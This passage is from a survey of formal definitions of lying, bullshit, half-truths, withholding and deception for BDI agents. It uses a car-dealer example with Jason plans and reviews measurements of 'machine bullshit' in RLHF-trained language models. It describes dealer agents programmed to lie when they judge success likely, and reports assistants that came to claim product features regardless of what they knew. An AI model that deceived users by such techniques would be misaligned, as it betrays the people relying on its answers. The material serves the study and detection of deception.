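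Frankfurt connects bullshit with ignorance, writing that it is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. This explains why people bullshit so often, but it doesn't imply that every ignorant speaker is indifferent to the truth. Caminada similarly points to journalists, consultants and analysts who need to appear knowledgeable to earn a living. He suggests that clients test an adviser on a small part of the field that they know well. This is a good way to catch an ignorant adviser, but an indifferent one would pass if their usual advice happened to be right in that area.

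The choice of definition also affects whether bullshit is better or worse than lying. Sakama and colleagues advise agents never to lie if bullshit would do, and note that Frankfurt mentions a similar rule. Frankfurt is quoting a father's advice to his son in an Eric Ambler novel, and he himself concludes that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. A liar has to keep track of the facts to depart from them, whereas someone who habitually says whatever suits him may stop paying attention to them. This is a reason to worry about indifferent speakers, but it gives little reason to worry about a dealer that checks its records for every car and guesses about the one with no record.

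### Objections to Frankfurt's account

G. A. Cohen argued in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002) that people who care about the truth can produce bullshit too. He was thinking especially of academic writing that nobody could make clear, although its author may sincerely take it for insight. On this view, the fault is in the text, whatever the writer's state of mind. A Jason message is less likely to have this fault, because its content is usually a term such as `clean(c7)` with a definite role in the program, but a sentence that a language model writes for the agent can have it. Wyatt, in *Output first*, makes the related proposal that we judge language models by the quality of their outputs instead of using an account like Frankfurt's.

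Thomas Carson objected in 2016 that bullshitters can care a great deal about saying only true things. Someone evading a question may choose every word carefully to avoid getting caught in a falsehood. For example, a buyer might ask whether c7 has crashed, and the dealer, which is penalised for any false assertion, might check each detail of the tyres and service history and then talk about them at length. Frankfurt could reply that the dealer attends to the facts only to get away with its evasion, which his account allows. But the dealer would then be a bullshitter that refuses to say anything it believes false, and it is odd to call such a speaker indifferent to whether its statements are true.

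Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis offered a refinement in *Bullshitting, Lying, and Indifference toward Truth* (2017). They treat conversation as a joint inquiry, in which people try to answer particular questions. A bullshitter doesn't care about making progress on the question under discussion. On this view, the evasive dealer is bullshitting if it talks about tyres merely to have something to say. If it wants to keep the buyer from learning about a crash, it isn't indifferent to the question, and "withholding information" seems a more accurate description. Stokke and Fallis accept that some lies are also bullshit, but think that most aren't, since a typical liar cares which answer the hearer accepts.

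This account suits agents that exchange explicit questions. An auditor can read the question in an ask message and check whether the reply addresses it. Whether the dealer cares if the buyer gets a true answer is still a fact about the dealer's goals and plans.

### Bullshit about one's own beliefs

In BIC, nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs. Suppose the dealer tells the buyer, "I believe c7 is clean." The content of this statement is $B_d(\psi)$, where ψ means that c7 is clean. For the statement to be bullshit, the dealer must have no view on whether it believes ψ:

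$$\neg B_d(B_d(\psi)) \land \neg B_d(\neg B_d(\psi)).$$

Sakama and colleagues prove that this is impossible. Their argument amounts to checking two cases:

1. If the dealer believes ψ, it is aware of believing it, so $B_d(B_d(\psi))$. The first half of the condition is false.
2. If the dealer doesn't believe ψ, it is aware of that too, so $B_d(\neg B_d(\psi))$. The second half is false.

The proof uses nothing about ψ itself, so it applies to beliefs on any subject, and the same argument covers intentions.

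BIC's assumption that agents are aware of lacking any belief they lack is hard to accept as a description of people. A salesman may tell customers that he has always believed in a brand without ever having asked himself whether he does. According to BIC, if he lacks the belief, he is aware of lacking it, so he is lying if he wants the customers to accept his claim. Frankfurt would reject this assumption. He ends his essay by denying that the truth about oneself is the easiest to know, and criticises people who have given up on describing the world correctly and try to be true to themselves instead. In his view, our natures are less stable than those of other things, and to that extent "sincerity itself is bullshit".

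For a Jason agent, the assumption of self-awareness is more reasonable. The dealer can run a query to find out whether it believes `clean(c7)` and get a definite result. But it runs the query only if the programmer has put it in a plan, so a dealer could tell every buyer that it believes the car is clean without ever checking. Such a dealer is as indifferent to the truth about its own beliefs as it is to the truth about the car. The theorem therefore holds only because BIC equates bullshit with ignorance. An agent with perfect access to its beliefs can't be ignorant of them, but it can still be indifferent to what they are and never use that access.

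### Indifference as a property of a program

Frankfurt's test concerns how a speaker arrives at a statement, and with a BDI agent we can look this up in the plans. The following two plans belong to different dealers:

```
+!answer(B,clean(C))
  <- .send(B,tell,clean(C)).      // never checks

+!answer(B,clean(C)) : not clean(C) & not ~clean(C)
  <- .send(B,tell,clean(C)).      // checks and finds nothing
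```

The first dealer calls every car clean without checking its beliefs about the car. (The deceiver in Sarkadi and colleagues' 2019 work also answers questions by a rule that doesn't check its belief about ψ.) Everything the second plan sends is bullshit in BIC, but that plan does depend on the dealer's beliefs about the car. Adding either `clean(c7)` or `~clean(c7)` to the belief base would stop it from running for c7.

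One plan isn't enough to tell whether a dealer is indifferent to the truth. The second dealer might have two more plans, one for cars it believes are clean and one for cars it believes have crashed, and both might also send `clean(C)`. All three plans would check the belief base, but the buyer would always hear "yes". Conversely, the first plan might run only after another plan has checked that the car is clean and set the goal of saying so.

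It is therefore better to compare the whole program's answers. Let Δ be a belief base from which neither ψ nor ¬ψ follows, and let $\mathit{ans}(\Delta)$ be the program's answer when someone asks about ψ. We can call the program indifferent to ψ if its answer asserts either ψ or ¬ψ, and

$$\mathit{ans}(\Delta) = \mathit{ans}(\Delta \cup \{\psi\}) = \mathit{ans}(\Delta \cup \{\neg\psi\}).$$

The test requires the answer to assert something, because otherwise a dealer that refuses every question would count as indifferent. To apply the test, an auditor needs a working copy of the dealer, so that the auditor can ask the same question three times and change only the dealer's belief about the car. A record of the dealer's messages and beliefs wouldn't be enough, because it shows only what the dealer said with the beliefs it actually had.

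This definition is one way of applying Frankfurt's idea to programs. Neither Panisson and colleagues nor Sakama and colleagues define bullshit this way. The definition also fails to distinguish a dealer that never looks at its records from one that always looks but has decided to say yes regardless. Frankfurt would probably call the second dealer a liar whenever it finds a crash report. An auditor could separate them by comparing everything the program does, including its actions before and after the answer. For example, a dealer that deletes the crash report before saying yes is responding to what it believes, although its answer stays the same.

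### Measuring indifference in language models

Researchers can't edit a language model's belief base, because it doesn't have one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, instead measure how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs over many questions. For each statement, they ask the model directly whether it is true and take the probability of a "yes" as the strength of its belief, $p$. They then record whether the model claims elsewhere that the statement is true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$). Their Bullshit Index is

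$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief in the statements that the model claims are true, and $\mu_0$ is the average for those it claims are false. $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements that the model claims are true. The quantity $r$ is a correlation between −1 and 1. Suppose a model is asked whether each of four cars is clean, and its beliefs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1:

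| Its claims about the four cars | $r$ | BI |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 0 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −1 | 0 |
| yes, no, yes, no | 0 | 1 |

The honest model and the consistent liar both score 0 on the index, which fits Frankfurt's description of them as playing on opposite sides in the same game. An honest mistake doesn't raise the score, because the index compares claims with beliefs, not with facts.

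In the main experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. Liang and colleagues varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest of three products had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or didn't know either way. They ran 3,600 scenarios with two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training rewards answers that people rate highly, in this case for immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

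| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| the product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| the product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in a similar way, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355.

If the assistant believed the information it had and wanted the customer to believe its claims, then by BIC's definitions the second row shows bullshit and the third row shows lies. Both became much more common. Under Frankfurt's account, all three rows have the same explanation: the assistant's answers came to depend less on the facts. Before training, the assistant was about 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when the product had it than when it didn't. After training, the difference was about 30 points, so the assistant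 had become less responsive to the truth but not completely indifferent to it. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confusing them about it.

They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in other advisory roles, where the index was 0.987 and 0.952 respectively. These scores are harder to interpret because the researchers used only scenarios in which the product had a known drawback, and counted whether the assistant disclosed it. If a model believed nearly all of the drawbacks were real, its beliefs hardly varied, and a correlation between them and its disclosures would be difficult to detect. The measure also counts silence about a drawback the same as a false denial.

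The index has more general problems. A dealer might always tell its regular customers the truth and always lie to strangers. If it sees equal numbers of both, and believes that half of the cars in each group are clean, the correlation is zero and the index is 1, the highest possible score for indifference, although every answer depends on what the dealer believes. For a dealer that says yes to every question, the index is undefined, because $\mu_0$ is calculated from "no" answers and there are none. The formula also doesn't cover a speaker that honestly says it doesn't know.

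Belief is also hard to measure, as it was in the MASK benchmark. The direct question in the shopping experiment allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model's lack of information about the feature could show up only in its probabilities. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

They also looked for bullshit in the wording of the answers, including empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims. This approach is closer to Cohen's and doesn't require knowing what the model believes. But when 1,200 people judged a sample of answers, they agreed only slightly more often than chance about which ones contained these faults.

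The shopping scenarios suggest a better test than the index. The three versions of each scenario differ only in what the assistant knows, much like the three runs of the Jason dealer. Comparing answers across the versions would reveal an assistant that says yes whatever it knows, and it wouldn't misclassify a dealer that lies only to strangers as indifferent.

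## What makes a statement deceptive

A car dealer that truthfully mentions last month's inspection to hide the car's crash is deceptive without lying or bullshitting. Definitions of deception differ on whether the speaker must say something it believes is false, whether it needs a model of the hearer's mind, and whether the hearer must end up deceived.

### Deception and lies with an objective

Liars usually want more than for the hearer to believe the lie. Sakama and colleagues therefore define a *lie with an objective*, in which the speaker $a$ says ψ so that the hearer $b$ will conclude φ:

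$$I_a(B_b(\varphi)) \land \neg B_a(B_b(\varphi)) \land B_a(B_b(\psi \rightarrow \varphi)) \land B_a(\neg\psi) \land C_{ab}(\psi).$$

A statement ψ is deceptive when the speaker believes ψ is false but says it, intending the hearer to believe a conclusion φ. The speaker doesn't think the hearer already believes φ, but thinks the hearer takes φ to follow from ψ. For example, a salesperson tells a customer that a poor product is of high quality, knowing that the customer will buy it if it is.

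Sarkadi, in *Deception* (2018), gives almost the same conditions as a model of deceiving. A deceiver wants an interrogator to believe φ, knows that ψ is false, and knows that the interrogator takes φ to follow from ψ. It therefore says ψ, and the interrogator draws the conclusion. What one group of researchers calls deception is thus what the other calls a lie with a motive. Sarkadi also worked on the Jason definitions of Panisson and colleagues, but their definition of deception differs from his model in an important way:

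| Condition | Deception (Panisson and colleagues) | Model of deception (Sarkadi) | Lie with an objective (Sakama and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| says ψ | yes | yes | yes |
| wants the hearer to believe φ | yes | yes | yes |
| thinks the hearer takes φ to follow from ψ | yes | yes | yes |
| believes ψ is false | not required | yes | yes |
| believes φ is false | yes | only in the prose definition | not required |
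| doesn't think the hearer already believes φ | not required | not required | yes |

Sarkadi writes that a deceiver makes the interrogator believe something the deceiver believes is false, but in his model the deceiver only has to believe that the statement is false. The dealer might lie about the Renault's safety to make a sale but think the car is worth buying anyway. This lie fits Sarkadi's model and is a lie with an objective, but it isn't deception about whether to buy under Panisson and colleagues' definition. The remark about the inspection fits only their definition, because the dealer believes the statement and disbelieves the conclusion. If deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, their definition is better, because it concerns the belief the hearer is meant to reach.

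The last condition in the table is too strict, because people also lie to stop others from changing their minds. If the buyer already believes that c7 is clean and asks about a rumour that it crashed, the dealer has a good reason to deny the rumour.

### True statements that mislead

The inspection remark is a half-truth. In the example Sakama and colleagues use, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent position at a company. He expects her to conclude that he will have a stable income. He doesn't tell her that the company is almost bankrupt, and he believes that his income won't be stable. With ψ for the permanent position and φ for the stable income, their definition is

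$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathit{HT}_{ab}(\psi,\varphi) \;\equiv\;& C_{ab}(\psi) \land B_a(\psi) \land I_a(B_b(\psi))\\
&\land \neg B_a(B_b(\varphi)) \land B_a(B_b(\psi \rightarrow \varphi))\\
&\land B_a(\neg\varphi) \land \neg C_{ab}(\neg\varphi) \land I_a(B_b(\varphi)).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line, the half-truth is an intentional sincere communication. The second line describes Mary's reasoning as John sees it. In the third, John believes the conclusion is false, doesn't tell Mary so, and intends her to believe it. He may have the further objective that Mary decide to marry him, and he doesn't have to believe that she won't.

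Mary's inference is reasonable, but she would give it up if she learned about the company's finances, and the formula can't express this. Sakama and colleagues claim that adding a second true statement to a half-truth can stop it from being a half-truth, but their logic implies otherwise. If Mary believes that a permanent position means a stable income, she must also believe that a permanent position at a failing company means a stable income, because the second belief follows from the first. John could therefore tell her about the bankruptcy, and his statement would remain a half-truth as long as he still thought she held the first belief.

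Their earlier version from 2010, which Heidenreich reproduces, handles this better. There the speaker expects the hearer to infer φ from ψ unless the hearer believes ¬φ. They called this deception at the time and later used essentially the same idea for half-truths. Jason can express such a default with negation as failure:

```
stable(P) :- permanent(P,Co) & not failing(Co).
```

With this rule, Mary derives that John has a stable income when he mentions the job, but no longer does so if she learns that the company is failing. To deceive her, John has to mention the job and withhold that the company is failing. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* gives a similar example about Tweety, the penguin from textbooks on default reasoning. Someone who hears only that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly.

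A speaker can also deceive by telling the truth to a hearer who won't believe it. Sarkadi points out that an interrogator who takes the deceiver for a liar will believe the opposite of whatever the deceiver says. Suppose the dealer truthfully says that a rival's car is clean, hoping the buyer will conclude that it has crashed. This isn't a half-truth in BIC, because the dealer doesn't want the buyer to believe the statement. The formula $B_a(B_b(\psi \rightarrow \varphi))$ doesn't fit either, because the buyer infers the crash from the dealer's saying that the car is clean, not from its being clean. Georg Meggle's 2000 definition covers the case by having the speaker believe $C_{ab}(\psi) \rightarrow B_b(\varphi)$, which means that communicating ψ will lead the hearer to believe φ.

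### Saying nothing

An agent withholds information, in the definition of Sakama and colleagues, if it believes ψ, doesn't communicate it, and intends the hearer not to believe it:

$$\mathit{WI}_{ab}(\psi) \;\equiv\; \neg C_{ab}(\psi) \land B_a(\psi) \land I_a(\neg B_b(\psi)).$$

A job applicant who doesn't mention a criminal record is withholding information, and so is a householder who won't tell a robber where the valuables are. Following Carson, Sakama and colleagues distinguish withholding information from concealing it, which requires doing something to hide it. A dealer that deletes a crash report, rather than just staying silent about the crash, is concealing information. Carson considers withholding wrong if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide the information. BIC can't represent any of these.

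The householder only needs the robber to remain ignorant and doesn't care whether he forms a false belief. The applicant probably wants the employer to believe that there is no record. Only the applicant is trying to deceive, if deception requires a false belief. The 2010 definition of withholding, as Heidenreich gives it, required the speaker to intend such a belief, so it would have excluded the householder. The later account puts this purpose in a separate definition, of withholding ψ with an objective φ, which adds three conditions to $\mathit{WI}_{ab}(\psi)$:

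$$I_a(B_b(\varphi)) \land \neg B_a(B_b(\varphi)) \land B_a(\neg B_b(\psi) \rightarrow B_b(\varphi)).$$

The last condition is that the speaker expects the hearer to believe φ if the hearer doesn't believe ψ. In the applicant's case, φ is that the applicant has no criminal record.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can lie by not making a statement, but silence can be a statement if people have agreed on it as a signal. Designers of agent systems could use such an agreement to turn withholding into lying. Suppose a marketplace requires dealers to report any known crash within a minute of a buyer's question, and buyers take the lack of a report to mean "no crash". A dealer that knows of a crash and stays silent has then made a false statement.

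### Whether a deceiver needs a theory of mind

In lies with objectives and half-truths, the speaker has a belief about how the hearer will reason. Sarkadi, following Isaac and Bridewell's work on why robots might need to deceive, holds that an artificial agent needs a theory of mind to deceive or detect deception, but not to lie. Panisson and colleagues likewise give their dealer a model of the buyer.

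Sarkadi argues that behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone is deceiving. Suppose a man who hates tea drinks it every day in front of a friend to make the friend think he likes it. The friend concludes that he likes tea, and so would anyone else who recorded only what he drank. To recognise the deception, an observer has to know what the man intends his friend to believe. The example also shows that deception doesn't require a statement.

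The model of the hearer can be a general theory of how people reason, without a record of what each person has said. Micah Clark built a "lying machine" that uses such a theory, exploiting common errors in human reasoning to make bad arguments convincing. Sakama and colleagues report that it reliably deceived ordinary people.

Biologists use the word "deception" for much simpler cases. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. Nobody supposes that the female has beliefs about what the male believes. The behaviour evolved because females that flashed this way ate better and left more offspring. Gramigna (2020) cites several recent studies of mimicry as deception in animal communication. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis discuss a broader view designed for these cases, on which a signal is deceptive if it misleads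 the receiver and benefits the sender. They argue that the leading formal versions of this view are flawed.

Learning can have a similar effect in machines. Sakama and colleagues mention robots that competed for food and learned to conceal information about it. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) cite a negotiation agent that learned to deceive by playing against itself, although nobody designed it to. These systems may have formed internal models of their opponents, but the learning method didn't require them to, because it rewarded successful behaviour.

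The disagreement affects how we classify a simple Jason plan:

```
+!answer(B,clean(C)) : ~clean(C) & inspected(C)
  <- .send(B,tell,inspected(C)).
```

Whenever a buyer asks about a car that has crashed but passed its inspection, this dealer mentions the inspection. The dealer has no beliefs about buyers, so it isn't deceiving anyone by Panisson and colleagues' definition, although its programmer may be. On the broader view, the dealer is deceiving buyers if mentioning the inspection increases its sales.

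We can distinguish this dealer from one with a theory of mind by having the buyer announce that it knows inspections don't cover past crashes. A dealer that mentioned the inspection because of what it expected the buyer to infer would now look for something else to say, while the dealer with the fixed plan would still mention it. An agent that learns from experience might also change its answer, but only after failing to sell to enough such buyers. Both dealers are a problem for someone who wants to protect buyers, but the one with a theory of mind is harder to guard against because it can adapt to a buyer it has never met.

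### Deceiving as an achievement

If the buyer doesn't believe the dealer's lie, the dealer has still lied, but in ordinary English it has only tried to deceive the buyer. Philosophers call "deceive" a success verb, like "persuade" or "cure". Mahon, whom Sakama and colleagues quote, says that philosophers agree that deceiving requires success. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, makes the same distinction. It treats a lie as an utterance intended to deceive, and the deceit as successful if the addressee believes the lie afterwards.

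The Jason definition describes what the dealer is trying to do. It also requires that the buyer really believe that φ follows from ψ, so a dealer that has misjudged the buyer's reasoning doesn't satisfy it. But the buyer doesn't have to end up believing φ.

Adding the buyer's belief to the definition isn't enough. Barry O'Neill defined deception as

$$I_a(B_b(\varphi)) \land B_a(\neg\varphi) \land B_b(\varphi).$$

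Suppose the buyer has read a false advertisement for c7 and believes that the car is clean. The dealer knows that it crashed and wants the buyer to keep believing the advertisement. By O'Neill's definition, the dealer has deceived the buyer without doing anything. Sakama and colleagues find this odd, so Heidenreich requires the deceiver to provide the evidence the hearer relies on. In his example, an estate agent dresses as an expert to impress a customer. If the customer believes the agent is an expert only because a friend said so, the agent hasn't deceived the customer.

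In Jason, the buyer's source annotations help to decide whether the dealer deceived it. If the buyer holds `clean(c7)[source(dealer)]`, its belief that the car is clean rests on what the dealer told it. If the annotation also lists an insurer, the buyer would have believed this anyway, and it is less clear that the dealer deceived it.

Sakama and colleagues represent the missing link with an operator $\Rightarrow$ for consequences. $p \Rightarrow q$ means that $q$ is a consequence of $p$, and implies that both are true. Deception by lying and deception by half-truth are then

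$$\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(\psi) \Rightarrow B_b(\psi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathit{HT}_{ab}(\psi,\varphi) \Rightarrow B_b(\varphi).$$

"Lies, bullshit and deception in agent programming languages" defines deception by bullshitting and by withholding information in the same way. These formulas do not specify what the hearer believed beforehand, so the speaker can deceive by maintaining a belief the hearer already holds.

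The formulas also leave open whether the hearer's belief is false, although Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief. Sartre's prisoner lied to the guards about where Gris was, but what he told them happened to be true. They believed him and found Gris there, yet under the formula he deceived them. The result is even stranger for bullshit. If the dealer is only guessing when it tells the buyer that the Renault is fast, and the buyer believes it and the car is fast, the dealer has still deceived the buyer under the formula, even though the buyer's belief is true and the dealer never thought it was false.

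### Deception by commission and omission

Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, formalise a classification by the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan, which goes beyond giving someone a new false belief. They use a logic of action and belief that Ingmar Pörn and others developed. In Heidenreich's summary, it has two operators for what an agent does. $E_a(\chi)$ means that $a$ brings about χ, and $F_a(\chi)$ means that $a$ lets χ continue. The deceiver can act either by saying something it believes is false (commission) or by not saying something it believes is true (omission). Each can have four effects, which makes eight forms of deception. If the dealer $d$ believes that c7 has crashed, and ψ means that it is clean, the forms are as follows:

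| Effect on the buyer | In symbols | Commission: the dealer says the car is clean | Omission: the dealer doesn't mention the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts to believe ψ | $E_d(B_b(\psi))$ | the buyer had no view and accepts the answer | the buyer assumes that a dealer would mention a crash |
| continues to believe ψ | $F_d(B_b(\psi))$ | the buyer had begun to doubt an advertisement and now stops doubting | the buyer goes on believing the advertisement |
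| stops believing ¬ψ | $E_d(\neg B_b(\neg\psi))$ | the buyer had heard about the crash and is now unsure | the buyer had heard about the crash but begins to doubt it because the dealer doesn't mention it |
| doesn't come to believe ¬ψ | $F_d(\neg B_b(\neg\psi))$ | the buyer was about to check the records and now doesn't bother | the buyer never finds out |

In the last two rows, the buyer has lost a true belief or failed to gain one, but it may have no false belief. A definition of deception that requires a false belief excludes these cases, and whether they count as deception is debatable. The householder who keeps the robber ignorant would fall into the bottom right cell. Sakama and Caminada also study intended deception separately, so their basic forms allow an agent to deceive unintentionally. Jonathan Adler also accepts unintentional deception, but Heidenreich sides with the majority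 who don't.

Sakama and Caminada describe deception as a kind of nonmonotonic causal reasoning, in which additional information can overturn a conclusion. When a buyer asks whether a car is clean, the dealer's "yes" normally causes the buyer to believe that it is, but not if the buyer also sees a photograph of the car wrecked.

None of the definitions of deception that Heidenreich reviewed met all his criteria. Sakama and Caminada's missed only one, because it doesn't mention the evidence the deceiver provides. In later work, Sakama attaches times to beliefs, so that an utterance at one moment can cause a belief at the next. He also distinguishes indirect deception, in which false information passes from person to person. For example, if the buyer sincerely repeats the dealer's lie to a friend, the friend forms a false belief that originated with the dealer.

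### Intention without a plan to read

A trained system usually has no plan library in which an auditor could look for an intention to deceive. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and several co-authors proposed a definition for such systems, under which an agent deceives another about φ if φ is false, the agent doesn't believe φ, and it intentionally causes the other to believe φ. They represent agents in causal models, which specify how decisions, chance events and payoffs affect one another. Roughly, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true.

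One of their examples is a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. The attacker earns 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. The defender earns 2 if the attacker leaves it alone, and 1 more if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. Suppose the attacker attacks only defenders that retreat. A weak defender then earns 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, as a strong one does. The attacker can't tell the two types apart and does best to leave every defender alone, since nine out of ten are strong. When the defender is weak, the attacker acts as though it were strong, and so has a false belief under the definition.

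Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a more detailed account of the intention involved. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action, guaranteed to produce the same outcome, would have been just as good. If the attacker were certain to leave a retreating defender alone, the weak defender would earn 3 by retreating and would have no reason to defend. It therefore defends with the intention of keeping the attacker away. Side effects fail this test. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys a neighbour's car doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

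The test can distinguish a deceptive half-truth from an innocent one. Suppose one dealer mentions the inspection because the buyer asked about it, and another mentions it only to hide a crash. If the buyer would believe that the car had never been in a crash whatever the dealer said, the first dealer would still have a reason to mention the inspection, but the second would not. Only the second dealer therefore intended the buyer to believe that the car had never been in a crash.

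Ward and colleagues note that BDI frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and don't easily accommodate statistical learning. Their own account includes a behavioural definition, which they apply to language models. It infers an agent's intentions from how the agent adapts when its environment changes. This definition matches the one based on the agent's own beliefs and goals only if the agent reliably finds the best action and adapts its behaviour only to gain something. A badly trained system could therefore intend to deceive without meeting the behavioural definition, because it adapts poorly.

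The definition of belief is also broad. The attacker in the game may think there is a one in ten chance that the defender is weak, and not attack because the odds favour holding back. It would be more natural to call this attacker uncertain than to say it falsely believes the defender is strong. Since every defender defends, the attacker learns nothing new from seeing one do so. The weak defender has stopped the attacker from finding out the truth, so its action belongs in the last row of Chisholm and Feehan's classification.

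The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Must the speaker believe the statement is false? | Must it have a model of the hearer's mind? | Must the hearer end up deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| deception in Jason (Panisson and colleagues) | no, but it must believe the conclusion is false | yes | no |
| lie with an objective (Sakama and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| half-truth (Sakama and colleagues) | no, it must believe the statement and disbelieve the conclusion | yes | no |
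| withholding information (Sakama and colleagues) | there is no statement | only an intention about what the hearer believes | no |
| deception by lying (Sakama and colleagues) | yes | only an intention about what the hearer believes | the hearer must believe the lie, which may happen to be true |
| eight forms of deception (Sakama and Caminada) | yes for commission; no statement for omission | no | yes, but losing or missing a true belief is enough |
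| misleading signals that benefit the sender (the view Fallis and Lewis discuss) | no | no | the signal must mislead |
| causal definition (Ward and co-authors, 2023) | no, but it must not believe what the hearer comes to believe | not explicitly, but it must act for the sake of the effect on the hearer | yes, and the belief must be false |

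## Deceiving a hearer who may distrust the speaker

The buyer in the 2018 Jason program believes every answer, so the dealer's lies can't fail. A year later, Sarkadi and colleagues published a model in which the hearer may distrust the speaker, and the speaker estimates its chance of success before it answers. They borrowed the idea from Interpersonal Deception Theory, which holds that when people deceive each other in conversation, the outcome depends partly on how much the hearer trusts the speaker and how skilfully the speaker communicates.

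### Estimating the chance of success

The model uses three numbers between 0 and 1. The hearer's trust in the speaker's answers is α. The speaker's communicative skill is β, which here means its skill at reading the hearer's trust. The speaker's confidence in its model of the hearer's beliefs is γ. The speaker multiplies them to estimate its chance of deceiving the hearer:

$$\theta = \alpha\beta\gamma.$$

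Sarkadi and colleagues don't explain how an agent should arrive at α, β and γ, so the programmer has to supply them. Each agent also has a profile, which sets a threshold:

| Profile | Threshold |
|---|---|
| reckless speaker | attempts to deceive if θ is at least 0.25 |
| cautious speaker | attempts to deceive if θ is at least 0.75 |
| credulous hearer | believes the answer if α is at least 0.25 |
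| sceptical hearer | believes the answer if α is at least 0.75 |

A hearer whose trust is below its threshold believes the opposite of what the speaker tells it.

Since β and γ can't exceed 1, θ can't exceed α. A cautious speaker attempts to deceive only if θ is at least 0.75. In that case α is also at least 0.75, so even a sceptical hearer will believe the answer, and the attempt always succeeds. By the same argument, a reckless speaker always succeeds against a credulous hearer. An attempt can fail only if a reckless speaker tries to deceive a sceptical hearer whose trust is between 0.25 and 0.75.

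The cautious speaker has this perfect record but rarely tries to deceive. If α, β and γ are equal, each must reach about 0.91 before the speaker tries.

The guarantee also depends on the formula's odd use of the hearer's actual trust, with poor skill at reading that trust only able to lower the estimate. A real dealer who reads people badly may well overestimate buyers' trust. Suppose a cautious dealer, with skill and confidence both at 0.9, mistakes a trust of 0.4 for 0.95. It would estimate its chance of success at 0.77 and lie despite its caution, and the sceptical buyer wouldn't believe it.

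### Choosing an answer

In the model's basic scenario, a buyer asks a dealer whether ψ is true. The dealer believes that ψ is false, and it thinks the buyer takes φ to follow from ψ. It wants the buyer to believe φ, which it explicitly believes is false, whereas the 2018 dealer had no view on whether the Renault was worth buying.

Sarkadi and colleagues work through a case with a cautious dealer and a sceptical buyer, where α is 0.4 and β and γ are both 0.8:

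1. The dealer supposes that it answers ¬ψ and that the buyer believes this. Nothing in its model of the buyer leads from ¬ψ to φ, so this answer wouldn't produce the belief it wants.
2. It supposes instead that it answers ψ. The buyer would believe ψ and conclude φ, which is what the dealer wants.
3. It estimates its chance of success as 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26.
4. This is below 0.75, so the dealer gives up the attempt and answers ¬ψ, as it believes.
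5. The buyer's trust of 0.4 is below its own threshold of 0.75. It takes the answer for a lie and believes ψ.
6. Since the buyer takes φ to follow from ψ, it concludes φ.

The dealer has told the truth, and the buyer has reached the false conclusion the dealer wanted. A reckless dealer would have lied, since an estimate of 0.26 is just enough for it to do so. The lie would have failed to deceive the buyer, who would have believed its opposite, which is the truth.

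In the other case, a reckless dealer tries to sell a BMW that it believes is unsafe and not worth buying. The buyer thinks that a safe car is worth buying and asks whether this one is safe. This time α, β and γ are all 0.8, so θ is about 0.51 and the dealer says the car is safe. The buyer is sceptical, but its trust of 0.8 is above its threshold, so it believes the answer and concludes that it should buy the BMW.

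A cautious dealer with the same figures would have admitted that the car was unsafe, because 0.51 is below 0.75. The buyer would have believed this too, and the dealer would have lost a sale they were certain to make by lying.

### The rules for questions and answers

To program these agents in Jason, Sarkadi and colleagues add four rules to its semantics:

| Rule | When it applies | What happens |
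|---|---|---|
| ASK1 | The buyer asks whether ψ. The dealer believes that the buyer is ignorant about ψ and would infer φ from it. The function Conf returns true. | The dealer answers ψ. |
| ASK2 | The conditions are the same, but Conf returns false. | The dealer answers ψ, ¬ψ or "ignorant", whichever matches its own beliefs. |
| RESPONSE1 | The answer ψ arrives, and the function Trust returns true. | The buyer adds ψ to its beliefs, with the dealer as source. |
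| RESPONSE2 | The answer ψ arrives, and Trust returns false. | The buyer adds ¬ψ to its beliefs, with the dealer as source. |

Conf compares the dealer's estimate θ with its threshold, and Trust does the same for the buyer's trust α.

ASK2 is a rule for answering honestly. ASK1 doesn't test whether the dealer believes ψ, so the answer it produces may be a lie, bullshit or the truth. The rule also doesn't test whether the dealer disbelieves φ. The accompanying explanation mentions the dealer's desire that the buyer believe φ, but the formal rule has no condition for it. A dealer that sincerely considers the BMW safe and worth buying could therefore also apply ASK1 as written.

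The rules also cover the half-truth about the inspection, where ψ is that the car passed and φ is that it has never crashed. If the dealer is confident, it follows ASK1 and answers that the car passed. A dealer that isn't confident follows ASK2, the honest rule, but gives the same half-true answer because it believes the car passed.

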